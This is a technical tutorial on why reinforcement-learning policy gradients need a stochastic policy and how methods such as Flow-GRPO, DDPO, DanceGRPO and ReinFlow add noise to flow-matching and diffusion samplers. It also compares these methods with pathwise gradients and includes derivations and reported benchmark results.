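# Why reinforcement learning needs a stochastic policy, and which generative models it can therefore align

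## What a policy gradient needs from a generative model

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, a person or a program gives that output a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the system's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Generative models write text, draw images, synthesise speech or steer robots, and AI developers use reinforcement learning to align them with what people want. The reward might come from a model of human preferences, a check that a mathematical answer is right, or a detector that counts the objects in a picture.

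Most of this work relies on policy gradients. A policy is the model viewed as a rule that assigns probabilities to outputs, or to the steps that lead to an output. A policy gradient is an estimate, based on sampled outputs and their rewards, of how to change the model's parameters to increase expected reward. The method suits language models well because they generate one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, draw each token at random, and compute the probability of every token they could have drawn. Many other generative models do not work this way, and a few lines of calculus show why that matters.

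### The log-derivative identity

Let $p_\theta(x)$ be the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ produces output $x$ (for continuous outputs such as images, the probability density), and let $R(x)$ be the reward. The expected reward is

$$J(\theta)=\int p_\theta(x)\,R(x)\,dx .$$

Only $p_\theta$ depends on the parameters, so the gradient is $\int R(x)\,\nabla_\theta p_\theta(x)\,dx$. That expression is correct but hard to use. It is not an average over the model's own outputs, so running the model and averaging will not estimate it. The way out is the rule for differentiating a logarithm, $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta = \nabla_\theta p_\theta / p_\theta$, which rearranges to $\nabla_\theta p_\theta = p_\theta \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$. Substituting gives

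$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\big[R(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)\big].$$

The gradient is now an average over outputs that the model generates. We can estimate it by generating a batch, scoring each output, multiplying each reward by the gradient of that output's log-probability, and taking the mean. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) named algorithms of this form REINFORCE and proved that their average update never points in a direction that lowers expected reward. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca et al., 2019) traces the estimator to the 1960s, when one of its first uses was in the design of stable nuclear reactors.

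The formula does not contain the derivative of the reward, so the reward can be a black box, such as a human rating, a unit test or a physics simulator. This is much of the method's appeal. But the method requires that sampling from $p_\theta$ be easy and that the gradient of $\log p_\theta$ be available in closed form, as *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) states.

Probabilities sum to one, so the average of $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$ over the model's outputs is zero. Subtracting a constant baseline from the reward therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged, but it can reduce the noise in the estimate. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage, and it measures how much better an output did than some reference level. Because that average is zero, the policy gradient also equals the covariance between the reward and the gradient of the log-probability,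 as Mohamed and colleagues point out. The gradient is therefore zero if the model gives the same output every time, or if its outputs differ but all earn the same reward.

The log-derivative formula can also give the wrong gradient if the set of possible outputs changes with the model's parameters. Suppose $x$ is uniform between 0 and $\theta$ and the reward is $x$ itself. Expected reward is $\theta/2$, so the true slope is $+1/2$, but the formula gives $-1/2$. Raising $\theta$ makes new outputs possible, and the formula misses their effect because samples from the old distribution never include them. Token probabilities and Gaussian noise mostly avoid this problem because they give every output some probability.

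This estimator requires a stochastic policy, one that can give different outputs for the same input, each with some probability. Learning from rewards does not always require randomness, since, as Williams remarked, a learner can also search systematically, and random outputs are just the common way to explore.

### A reward with a threshold

Suppose a generative model outputs a single number $x$, and the reward is 1 if $x$ exceeds 1 and 0 otherwise. A deterministic model that always returns $x=0$ gets a reward of 0, and would still get 0 if its output changed slightly to 0.01. Because the reward is flat around the current output, running the model repeatedly gives no indication that larger numbers would be better.

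Now let the model draw $x$ from a normal distribution with mean $\mu=0$ and standard deviation $s$. The gradient of the log-density with respect to the mean is then $(x-\mu)/s^2$, a case Williams worked out. Some draws land above 1 and earn the reward, and each of these pushes the mean upwards. The expected reward is the probability that $x$ exceeds 1, and its slope with respect to the mean is $\varphi(1/s)/s$, where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density.

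| Spread $s$ | Chance of earning the reward | Gradient of expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.242 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.108 |
| 0.1 | about 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | about 8 × 10⁻²² |

At $s=0.1$ the mathematics still holds and the gradient still points in the right direction, but a trainer would need about $10^{23}$ draws to see one success. A formally stochastic policy can therefore be deterministic in practice.

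Too much spread can also weaken the gradient, which in this example peaks at $s=1$ and falls to 0.176 at $s=2$. After learning, spread still causes errors. A model with mean 2 and $s=1$ misses the threshold 16% of the time, while a deterministic model that always returned 2 would never miss. Williams saw the spread as a control on exploration and let the learner adjust it along with the mean.

The example is deliberately difficult because its reward has no slope to follow. If the reward rose smoothly towards a target, a deterministic model could learn from the reward's derivative, which is the idea behind the deterministic policy gradient.

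### The probability ratio and the group advantage

The plain estimator has a practical weakness. It is valid only for outputs from the current parameters, so after one update the whole batch is stale, and generating a fresh one is often the expensive part of training. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced the fix that most later methods inherit, under the abbreviation PPO. It reweights old outputs by the ratio

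$$\rho(\theta)=\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(x)},$$

the probability of an output under the new parameters divided by its probability under the parameters that generated it. With $A$ for the advantage, PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number such as 0.2. At the old parameters the ratio is 1 and the gradient is the ordinary policy gradient. Once the ratio of a good output has risen past $1+\epsilon$, pushing it higher brings no further gain, and the same holds for a bad output below $1-\epsilon$. This is weaker than it may look. As the textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) stresses, clipping limits the incentive to move the ratio and places no hard limit on the ratio itself.

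PPO usually gets its baseline from a second network that learns to predict the reward. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, does without one. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, introduced it. For each prompt the model generates a group of $G$ outputs with rewards $R_1,\dots,R_G$, and output $i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{S},$$

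where $\bar R$ is the average reward in the group and $S$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

The rest follows PPO. Each token has its own ratio, all tokens in an answer share that answer's advantage, and a KL penalty (a term that grows as the new policy departs from a reference model) keeps the model near where it started. The estimate differs slightly from the textbook gradient because the group mean includes the output being evaluated, which multiplies the gradient by $(G-1)/G$, and because dividing by the standard deviation weights some prompts more than others.

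The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO tends to use many samples per prompt, because it computes each output's advantage by comparing it only with the others in its group. *DeepSeekMath* used 64. In the threshold example, a group of 64 draws at $s=1$ almost always contains a success. At $s=0.5$, about 23% of groups contain none, so all their rewards and advantages are zero. If the model is deterministic, all 64 outputs for a prompt are identical and receive the same reward, so the advantages are zero on every prompt.

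Both methods also depend on the ratio, so they require computing the probability of the same output under two settings of the parameters and differentiating the result. How the model generates its output determines whether this takes little compute or is infeasible.

### How the main kinds of model generate

A language model of the usual autoregressive kind produces a text $y$ one token at a time, each conditioned on the tokens before it. By the chain rule of probability,

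$$\log p_\theta(y)=\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t}),$$

and the network has already computed every term on the right in order to draw the tokens. The network's internal arithmetic is deterministic, and randomness enters only with the final draw. That is enough. Williams showed that a network with random output units and deterministic hidden units can learn in this way, with ordinary backpropagation carrying the gradient through the deterministic part.

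Most image, video and speech generators start from noise. A diffusion model learns to reverse a fixed forward process, which turns a clean sample into noise by adding a little Gaussian noise at a time. The classic sampler starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps. At each step, the network predicts the mean of a Gaussian distribution over the next, slightly cleaner sample, and the sampler draws that sample from the distribution.

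A flow-matching model generates data by following a smooth velocity field instead of taking noisy steps. A straight line, $x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,x_1$, joins a data sample $x_0$ to a noise sample $x_1$, and the velocity along it is $x_1-x_0$. Training picks random pairs and random times and fits a network $v_\theta(x_t,t)$ to this velocity by least squares. Many lines cross at any given point, so the network learns their average velocity there. Following the learned field backwards from $t=1$ to $t=0$ turns noise into data.

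An ODE sampler solves the ordinary differential equation $dx_t/dt=v_\theta(x_t,t)$ in small steps and adds no randomness after the start, so the starting noise determines the output. An SDE (stochastic differential equation) sampler adds fresh noise at every step and corrects the drift to compensate. A standard formula gives the correction that preserves the marginal distribution, meaning that at each moment the partly generated samples have the same overall distribution as under the ODE, although individual paths differ. Choi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, write both samplers as one equation with a parameter for the noise level, which gives the ODE when set to zero.

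*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how to treat such a sampler as a policy. The state is the prompt, the time and the partly generated sample. The action is the next sample, and the reward comes only with the finished image. Under an SDE sampler, each action is drawn from a Gaussian with a mean given by the network and a spread set by the sampler. The log-probability of a step is therefore little more than a squared distance from that mean, which takes almost no computation to evaluate and differentiate, and PPO or GRPO can treat the denoising steps much as they treat tokens.

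### Why random starting noise is not enough

An ODE sampler still gives a different image for every seed, so a trainer can generate a group from different seeds, collect different rewards and compute valid advantages. But the ratio causes a problem, which differs depending on what counts as the policy's action.

Suppose the actions are the sampler's steps. The probability of a whole rollout (an output generated for scoring, together with the steps that produced it) is the probability of its starting point times the probabilities of the actions and of the environment's responses. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that only the action probabilities contribute to the gradient of the logarithm, because the starting point and the environment do not depend on $\theta$. But here the starting point is the starting noise, which is the sampler's only source of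 randomness, so all the randomness is in a term whose gradient is zero. Each later step is fully determined by the one before it and so has no density to differentiate. Choi and colleagues make the same observation by starting with Gaussian steps and noting that their distribution degenerates as the noise goes to zero. The $s^2$ in the denominator of the threshold example's gradient is the one-dimensional version of this problem.

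Suppose instead that the action is the finished image. Then the policy does have a density. The threshold example already contains a case, since a normal draw is the same thing as a standard normal number $z$ sent through the deterministic map $x=\mu+sz$, and the density of $x$ is the density of $z$ divided by the stretching factor $s$. A flow does the same in many dimensions and by many small stretches. If $x_1$ is the noise from which the ODE arrives at $x_0$, then

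$$\log p_\theta(x_0)=\log p_{\text{noise}}(x_1)+\int_0^1 \nabla\!\cdot v_\theta(x_t,t)\,dt .$$

Texts that put the noise at time 0, such as *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024), have a minus sign before the integral. The integrand is the divergence of the velocity field, which measures how fast the field pulls neighbouring points apart.

For a sample of $D$ numbers, the divergence is the sum of the diagonal of a $D\times D$ matrix of derivatives, and computing that matrix takes $D$ backpropagation passes, as the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) explains. A modest grid of 64 by 64 positions with 16 channels holds 65,536 numbers, so computing the log-density of one image over 40 sampling steps takes about 2.6 million passes. Training then has to differentiate that log-density with respect to the parameters, and repeat both computations for every image in every group.

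Hutchinson's trace estimator multiplies the matrix on both sides by a random vector, which takes one pass, and the average over such vectors is the exact divergence. According to *Carré du champ flow matching* (2025), this reduces the computation from order $D^2$ to order $D$. The resulting estimate of the log-density is unbiased but noisy. *Generative Models* calls the effect of the noise negligible in practice, but *Equivariant Flows* (2020), a study of simulated particle systems, reports errors that grow quickly with the number of particles, enough to make it impossible to reweight samples by their estimated densities.

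The second account is more worrying for policy gradients, because the PPO ratio is itself a reweighting. The ratio exponentiates a difference of log-densities, so even unbiased noise in that difference biases the ratio. For example, a Gaussian error with standard deviation 1 inflates the average ratio by about 65%. Reusing the same random vectors for the old and new parameters would remove part of the error. Even without this noise, the log-densities would still be approximate. *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026) points out that in diffusion models both the network and the numerical solution of the equation are inexact.

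Liu and colleagues give two reasons why GRPO does not fit an ODE sampler. One is the compute needed to calculate the divergence. The other, which they give more weight, is that a seed alone provides too little exploration. The amount of exploration is a matter of degree, like the spread in the threshold example. The compute needed to calculate the likelihood is the firmer obstacle, and Nahim, Khan and Ju (2026), in *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning*, interpret much of the literature on training flow policies online as a search for updates that avoid it.

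### Four classes of system

Generative systems differ, then, in whether their outputs vary and in whether anyone can compute how probable an output was.

| Class | Examples | Position of a policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Random, with computable probabilities | Language models that sample tokens; the individual steps of an SDE sampler | Works directly |
| Random, with costly or only bounded probabilities | Finished outputs of flow-matching and diffusion models | Needs an estimate or a stand-in for the likelihood |
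| Random, with no usable density | Generators that send noise through a map with no practical inverse | Has samples and rewards but no ratio |
| Not random at all | Predictors that return one answer per input; reasoning steps that pass continuous vectors straight on | Has neither variation nor a ratio |

In the second row, "bounded" refers to diffusion models. The probability of a finished image is a sum over all the noisy paths that could have led to it. That sum is intractable, but the ELBO gives a computable lower bound on the logarithm of that probability.

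The third row needs more explanation. The change-of-variables rule that gives a flow its density applies to invertible maps. A generator might turn 100 random numbers into an image with many thousands of pixel values. Its outputs then occupy a thin sheet in the space of all images, so they have no density over that space. Or it might map many noise vectors to the same output, which makes recovering them all impractical. Sampling from such a model is easy, and Mohamed and colleagues note that one can still differentiate along the sampling path without an inverse, provided that the reward is also differentiable.

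A system's class depends as much on how people run it as on its architecture. A language model that always takes the most probable token moves from the first row to the last, even though its weights are the same. A flow-matching model moves from the second row to the first when an SDE sampler replaces the ODE sampler and each sampling step is treated as an action.

Researchers have used four methods to train the systems in the lower three rows on a reward. The first adds noise to the sampler so that its steps have probabilities. The second differentiates the reward through the sampler with respect to the model's parameters. The third trains on pairs of better and worse outputs, or weights the model's training loss by reward. The fourth keeps the sampler deterministic and randomises something else.

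## Adding noise to a deterministic sampler

A developer can replace a flow-matching model's ODE sampler with an SDE sampler without changing the model's weights, which makes it possible to use policy gradients with a black-box reward. After training with the noisy SDE sampler, the developer can deploy the deterministic ODE sampler. If the SDE has the same marginal distributions as the ODE, both samplers produce the same distribution of finished images, so in principle training with the SDE sampler has no drawback.

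### Denoising steps as actions

Researchers first applied this idea to diffusion models, because the classic diffusion sampler is already random. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, introduced denoising diffusion policy optimization, or DDPO. The probability of a finished image is intractable, so DDPO treats each step of the sampler as an action. For a prompt $c$, the step from $x_t$ is a Gaussian draw with mean $\mu_\theta(x_t,c,t)$ and a fixed variance $\sigma_t^2$ in every direction, and the policy gradient is

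$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[R(x_0,c)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\Big].$$

This gradient is correct for finished images, even though it doesn't include any image's probability. The reward depends only on the image at the end of a path, so its average over paths equals its average over images. A trainer can therefore differentiate the path's probability, which is a product of known Gaussians.

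Black and colleagues built two versions. One uses the formula unchanged and allows only one update per batch of images. The other adds PPO's probability ratio and clipping, which allow several updates per batch. Their rewards included the image's file size after JPEG compression, its predicted aesthetic rating, and the similarity between the prompt and a vision-language model's description of the image. A black-box reward can target a property like file size, which a program can measure immediately but a user cannot ask for in a prompt, because captions rarely mention it.

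Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) independently arrived at the same formulation in *DPOK*. They held the covariance of each step constant and trained only the mean, so the level of exploration stayed fixed throughout training. They also wanted to penalize the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and pretrained models' distributions over finished images. That divergence is intractable, but they proved that the sum of the KL divergences at the individual steps is an upper bound on it. Because the two models' Gaussians at each step have the same covariance, each term in the sum is a scaled squared distance between their means.

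These early systems trained on few prompts. Black and colleagues used at most 398 at once, and they describe DPOK as mostly training a separate model for each prompt. A larger obstacle arose when image generation moved to flow matching, because the usual sampler for those models has no Gaussian steps to treat as actions.

### An SDE with the same marginal distributions

Liu and colleagues removed this obstacle in May 2025 with Flow-GRPO, which adds noise to each step of the sampler. The noise solves both problems they raised with an ODE sampler, that its likelihood takes a lot of computation and that it doesn't explore. But uncorrected noise would also spread the samples out and spoil the images, so the drift, which is the deterministic part of each step, has to change by exactly enough to undo the spreading.

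The Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how a probability density evolves under drift and noise, gives the size of that change. Let $s=1-t$, so that $s$ increases as the sampler goes from noise to data. The ODE moves each sample at velocity $-v$, and its density $p$ obeys

$$\partial_s p=\nabla\!\cdot(v\,p).$$

Now consider an SDE with an unknown drift $g$ and noise of strength $\sigma$, which may vary with time. Its density obeys

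$$\partial_s p=-\nabla\!\cdot(g\,p)+\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\nabla^2 p .$$

Since $\nabla p=p\,\nabla\log p$, the last term equals $\nabla\!\cdot\big(\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\,p\,\nabla\log p\big)$. As far as the density is concerned, then, noise acts like an extra drift of $-\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\nabla\log p$, which pushes samples away from crowded regions. Choosing

$$g=-v+\tfrac{\sigma^2}{2}\nabla\log p$$

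cancels that push and makes the two equations identical. Both samplers start from the same noise distribution, so their densities agree at every later moment. Individual paths still differ, and that is the variation a policy gradient needs. Liu and colleagues reach the same equation by a longer route, through an SDE that runs from data to noise and a standard formula for reversing it.

The correction contains $\nabla\log p$, known as the score, which points towards regions of higher density. A flow-matching network predicts velocity and was never trained to output a score. For the usual straight path with Gaussian noise, however, the velocity contains the same information. Recall that $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t x_1$, where $x_0$ is data and $x_1$ is noise, and that the network learns the average of $x_1-x_0$ at each point. Adding $(1-t)(x_1-x_0)$ to $x_t$ leaves exactly $x_1$. The network's best guess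 of the noise is therefore

$$\hat x_1=x_t+(1-t)\,v_\theta(x_t,t).$$

Given $x_0$, the sample $x_t$ is Gaussian with mean $(1-t)x_0$ and standard deviation $t$, and the score of that Gaussian is $-x_1/t$. Averaging over all the pairs of data and noise that could have produced $x_t$ gives a score of $-\hat x_1/t$, so no second network is needed to estimate it.

Substituting this score and returning to $t$, which runs from 1 down to 0, gives one step of the sampler:

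$$x_{t+\Delta t}=x_t+\Big[v_\theta+\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\,\hat x_1\Big]\Delta t+\sigma_t\sqrt{|\Delta t|}\;z,\qquad \Delta t<0,$$

where $z$ is a fresh draw of standard Gaussian noise. The sign matters. The time step is negative in the drift, so the step subtracts the velocity and some extra predicted noise, while the size of the random term depends on the absolute value of the time step. Liu and colleagues write $\sqrt{\Delta t}$ and leave the reader to supply the absolute value. Models that put noise at time 0 and data at time 1 need the signs changed throughout, and Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWSE-GRPO*, work through the substitution for a speech model of that kind.

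The noise strength follows the schedule $\sigma_t=a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$, and Liu and colleagues set $a=0.7$. The noise strength is then 2.1 at $t=0.9$, 0.7 at $t=0.5$ and 0.23 at $t=0.1$, so most of the exploration happens while the picture is still mostly noise. The formula is infinite at $t=1$, so an implementation needs a finite value for the first step.

The new and reference models share the same $\sigma_t$, so the KL penalty at each step has a closed form:

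$$D_{\text{KL}}=\frac{|\Delta t|}{2\sigma_t^2}\Big(1+\frac{1-t}{2t}\,\sigma_t^2\Big)^{2}\,\big\|v_\theta-v_{\text{ref}}\big\|^2 .$$

The KL divergence between the fine-tuned policy and the reference policy at each sampling step is the squared difference between their velocity predictions, multiplied by a number that depends only on the time and the noise schedule. Computing it takes one extra pass through the reference network.

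The two samplers match exactly only with infinitely small steps and a perfectly learned velocity. Training also moves the network away from the average velocity that the score formula assumes, which is one reason the noisy and deterministic samplers can get different rewards.

### One step with numbers

For example, suppose one coordinate of a partly generated image is 0.6 at $t=0.5$, the network predicts a velocity of 0.4, and the time step is $-0.1$. The predicted noise is then $0.6+0.5\times0.4=0.8$, and the schedule gives $\sigma_t=0.7$.

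The ODE sampler would move the coordinate to $0.6-0.1\times0.4=0.56$. The SDE sampler adds a correction of $0.49\times0.8=0.392$ to the velocity, so the drift is 0.792 and the mean of the next value is $0.6-0.0792=0.521$. This mean is lower than the ODE's value because the SDE step removes more of the predicted noise to compensate for the fresh noise it adds. The fresh noise has standard deviation $0.7\times\sqrt{0.1}=0.221$, so if the draw is $z=1$, the next value is 0.742.

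Suppose the finished image scores above its group's average, and an update lowers the predicted velocity at this point from 0.4 to 0.3. The mean of the step rises from 0.521 to 0.533, closer to the value the sampler drew. The probability ratio for this coordinate is 1.056, so the sampled value has become about 6% more likely. PPO clips the ratio at 1.2, so if this were the only coordinate, further increases would still be rewarded.

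The KL divergence between the old and new steps is only about 0.0016 for one coordinate. Divergences add up across coordinates, so the same change to all 65,536 numbers in the previous section's example would give a divergence of about 104. Updates to a real image model must therefore make a far smaller change to each coordinate's velocity.

### Results on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium

Liu and colleagues tested the method on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image generator. They trained low-rank adapters (small matrices added to the existing weights) on 24 GPUs, with groups of 24 images per prompt at a resolution of 512 by 512 pixels. One reward came from GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check whether a picture has the right objects, counts, colours and positions. For counting prompts, the reward fell in proportion to the error in the number of objects. In a separate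 run, the model had to draw a sign bearing given words, and the reward fell as the number of characters needing correction rose.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval, overall | 63% | 95% |
| GenEval, counting | 50% | 95% |
| GenEval, relative position | 24% | 99% |
| GenEval, matching attributes to objects | 52% | 86% |
| Rendering text | 59% | 92% |
| GenEval-style prompts with 20 object classes absent from training | 64% | 90% |
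| Drawing 5 or 6 objects after training on 2 to 4 | 13% | 48% |

The 95% GenEval score shows that the policy gradient can optimise a demanding reward, but it is weaker evidence of general skill, because the training prompts came from the benchmark's own scripts and the reward used the same kind of automatic check as the test. Liu and colleagues did remove training prompts that duplicated test prompts.

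The last two rows of the table are better evidence of that, as is T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark with different objects and relationships. On that benchmark, the same model's score for two-dimensional spatial relations rose from 0.285 to 0.545 and its numeracy score from 0.593 to 0.675. Its texture score fell slightly, from 0.734 to 0.724. General image quality on unrelated prompts stayed close to its original level as long as training included the KL penalty.

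Generating images takes much of the time in this kind of training, so Liu and colleagues generated training images with 10 denoising steps instead of the usual 40. They kept 40 steps for testing. This made training more than four times as fast without lowering the final reward. Going down to 5 steps brought no consistent further gain.

The 10-step training images have blurred details and shifted colours, whereas 40-step SDE images look the same as 40-step ODE images. The poorer images are good enough for training because GRPO only compares images within a group. If a prompt asks for four giraffes and all 24 images are blurred, the ones that show four giraffes still get higher rewards, and what the network learns from them carries over to the longer sampling schedule. The comparison would be less informative for a reward that measured sharpness.

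### Video and speech

Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025) published a closely related method in *DanceGRPO* the same month. They wrote SDE samplers for diffusion and flow-matching models and trained both with the same GRPO objective, using more than 10,000 prompts in every run. They report that DDPO and DPOK became unstable on large prompt sets. The improvements carried over to deterministic sampling when they evaluated their trained models with ODE samplers.

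Their main extension was to video. They trained HunyuanVideo, which generates video from text, with a reward model called VideoAlign that scores visual quality and motion. Training raised the visual-quality score from 4.51 to 7.03 and the motion score from 1.37 to 3.85. For SkyReels-I2V, which animates a still image, they optimised only motion and raised that score by 91%. Because these scores come from the reward model used in training, they are stronger evidence that the optimisation worked than that the videos improved. Artists who compared outputs on 200 prompts for each video model preferred those from the trained models, which is some independent evidence of improvement. Training used 64 GPUs for text-to-video, compared with 32 for the flow-based image models.

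DanceGRPO gives every output in a group the same starting noise. Xue and colleagues found that, in video generation, different starting noises led to unstable training and reward hacking, where the measured reward rises while the quality it is supposed to track falls. When the starting noise is shared, outputs in a group differ only because of the noise added during sampling.

They also tried a reward similar to the threshold example, giving an image 1 if its score from an aesthetic-preference model exceeded 0.28 and 0 otherwise. The reward rose during training even though it has no useful gradient.

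The choice of reward still matters, because a better sampler supplies usable gradients for whatever reward the developer chooses, including a poor one. When Xue and colleagues trained the image model FLUX on the aesthetic-preference score alone, its GenEval score fell from 0.659 to 0.561 and its pictures looked unnatural and oily. Adding a second reward for agreement between text and image raised the GenEval score to 0.687.

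The approach has since spread to 3D generation, robotics and speech, according to the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026). For example, Wang and colleagues applied the exact conversion to speech enhancement, which recovers clean speech from a noisy recording. They kept the network's architecture and trained 1.57 million adapter parameters for a 46-million-parameter model. A standard automatic rating of overall quality rose from 3.37 to 3.55 on recordings without reverberation, and from 3.12 to 3.36 on real recordings.

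### Samplers without an exact conversion

The conversion depends on a straight path between data and Gaussian noise, and on steps small enough that the continuous equations approximate them well. Some systems do not meet these conditions, and the developers of others chose a different source of randomness.

**Predicting a variance.** Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *F5R-TTS*, applied GRPO to a flow-matching text-to-speech model a month before Flow-GRPO appeared. Their model uses a straight path from Gaussian noise, so the exact conversion would have been possible. Instead, they changed the last layer of the network to predict a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for the velocity, and trained it with the loss

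$$\frac{\big(\mu-(x_1-x_0)\big)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\log\sigma .$$

(Their notation puts noise at time 0, so the velocity has the opposite sign, but the loss has the same form.) Each step then has a Gaussian probability that GRPO can use. However, nothing corrects the mean for the added randomness, and the spread reflects how uncertain the velocity is at a given point, rather than a chosen level of exploration as in Flow-GRPO.

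The other drawback is that an existing model needs retraining before reinforcement learning can start. Sun and colleagues ran a million pretraining updates on 7,226 hours of Mandarin speech, then only 1,100 GRPO updates. They rewarded intelligibility, measured by a speech recogniser's word error rate, and similarity to the target speaker's voice. On the general test set, the original design had an error rate of 2.10% and a similarity of 0.698. Predicting a variance changed these to 2.01% and 0.689, and GRPO then brought them to 1.48% and 0.730. Almost all of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. On difficult texts such as tongue twisters, the error rate fell only from 11.30% to 10.63%.

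**Leaving out the correction.** In other models, the score really is unavailable. Höllmer and Martiniani (2026), in *Open Materials Generation with Inference-Time Reinforcement Learning*, work with models that predict the arrangement of atoms in a crystal. These models can start from distributions other than a Gaussian and follow curved paths, in which case the velocity no longer determines the score. Their solution is to add a small amount of noise to each ODE step and omit the correction:

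$$x_{t+\Delta t}=x_t+v_\theta\,\Delta t+\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}\;z .$$

Time runs from noise at 0 to data at 1. The steps are Gaussian, so the policy gradient is valid for this noisy sampler, but its marginal distributions are not quite the same as the ODE's because it omits a correction term. That term is proportional to $\sigma_t^2$ and the random movement to $\sigma_t$, so halving the noise halves the exploration but cuts the missing correction to a quarter. At low noise levels, Höllmer and Martiniani found almost no change in the quality of the crystals.

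They could test the shortcut directly because one of their pretrained models predicts both a velocity and a score. They rewarded low energy, which is a sign of a stable structure, and trained the model with and without the correction. Both versions generated structures with about 0.5 electronvolts per atom less energy than the original model's, using 50 sampling steps instead of 740. The share of structures that matched a known crystal stayed about the same. Much of the energy advantage disappeared after a standard relaxation procedure adjusted the atoms, although structures from the two versions needed fewer relaxation steps.

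The corrected sampler tolerated much more noise before its structures deteriorated. Höllmer and Martiniani accept that in other applications, the best level of exploration may require more noise than the uncorrected sampler can tolerate. Their comparison supports omitting the correction where a little noise is enough, as it was for these crystals.

A robot has to choose actions quickly, so its flow policy may use only one to four denoising steps. An argument that assumes infinitely small steps is unreliable when the steps are this large. An earlier method, *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization* (2024), extended the DDPO approach to robots by nesting the denoising steps inside the steps that the robot takes in its environment. It relied on the randomness that diffusion policies already have.

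*ReinFlow* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) adds noise to flow policies and uses a small second network to set the amount. At each denoising step, the next value of the action is drawn from a Gaussian. Its mean is the result of the ordinary ODE step, and its standard deviation comes from the noise network, which takes the current action, the time and the robot's observations as input. PPO trains both networks together. With a single denoising step and a given starting noise, the action follows a multidimensional version of the normal distribution in the threshold example, with a learned mean and spread.

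Zhang and colleagues call the resulting likelihood exact, and it is so for any step size, because they define the policy as the noisy sequence of steps itself. This differs from the exactness in Flow-GRPO, because the noisy policy is not designed to reproduce the distribution of the original ODE. That matters less here than it would for an image generator, because the aim is to find actions that work better than the demonstrations the robot learned from, and staying close to those demonstrations can get in the way. In a simulated humanoid task, a penalty for moving away from the earlier policy held back learning.

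The amount of noise affected performance more than anything else Zhang and colleagues varied. On a simulated four-legged walker, a standard deviation of 0.01 left the reward near its starting level, while a large enough one led to policies that earned about three times as much. The threshold example showed the same pattern. The noise network can reduce the noise when exploration stops being useful, and Zhang and colleagues saw the noise shrink as success rates approached 100%.

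After training, the robot runs the deterministic flow again, without the noise network. Rewards in the locomotion tasks grew by an average of 135%, and across all tasks training took 63% less time than with the diffusion-based method. For picking up a can and for fitting a nut onto a peg, the trained policies needed only one denoising step. All of these experiments took place in simulation, where a robot can try thousands of noisy actions without causing damage.

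## Sending the reward's gradient through the sampler

A trainer needs to add noise to a sampler only when using a policy gradient. There is little alternative to policy gradients for language models, because drawing a token is a discrete choice and no derivative passes through it. But an ODE sampler's finished image is a smooth function of the model's parameters, so if the reward is a smooth function of the image, ordinary backpropagation gives the reward's gradient with respect to every parameter. Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026) build on this difference in *LeapAlign*. They object that policy gradients, borrowed from language models, introduce considerable randomness and variance.

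### The pathwise gradient

Let $z$ be the starting noise and let $G_\theta$ stand for the whole ODE sampler, so that the finished image is $x_0=G_\theta(z)$. The expected reward is the average of $R(G_\theta(z))$ over $z$, and the distribution of $z$ does not depend on $\theta$. If the reward is smooth, the derivative can therefore move inside the average:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\Big(\frac{\partial G_\theta(z)}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla R(x_0)\Big].$$

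This is the pathwise gradient. It contains no probabilities, so it needs no likelihood, no ratio and no noise after the start of sampling. It would work even for a model that gave one fixed output per prompt. But it does need $\nabla R$, the derivative of the reward, which the policy gradient doesn't require.

The pathwise gradient gets far more information from each image than a policy gradient does, because it uses the reward's slope in every coordinate of the image instead of just the reward itself. Suppose a generator outputs $D$ numbers, equal to a trainable mean plus Gaussian noise, and the reward is linear with slope $g$. The pathwise estimate of the gradient with respect to the mean is exactly $g$ on every draw, while the policy-gradient estimate equals $g$ only on average. Even with the best constant baseline, the policy-gradient estimate's variance, summed over the coordinates,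 is $(D+1)\|g\|^2$. For an image of 65,536 numbers, a trainer would have to average about 65,000 outputs to reduce the estimate's noise to the size of the signal. The gap is narrower for a real network, whose parameters move many coordinates together, and Flow-GRPO made good progress with groups of 24 images.

The pathwise estimate fails in the threshold example. The reward there is flat everywhere except at the jump, so the estimate is zero on every draw, and averaging more draws would not bring it closer to the true gradient, which is 0.242 at $s=1$.

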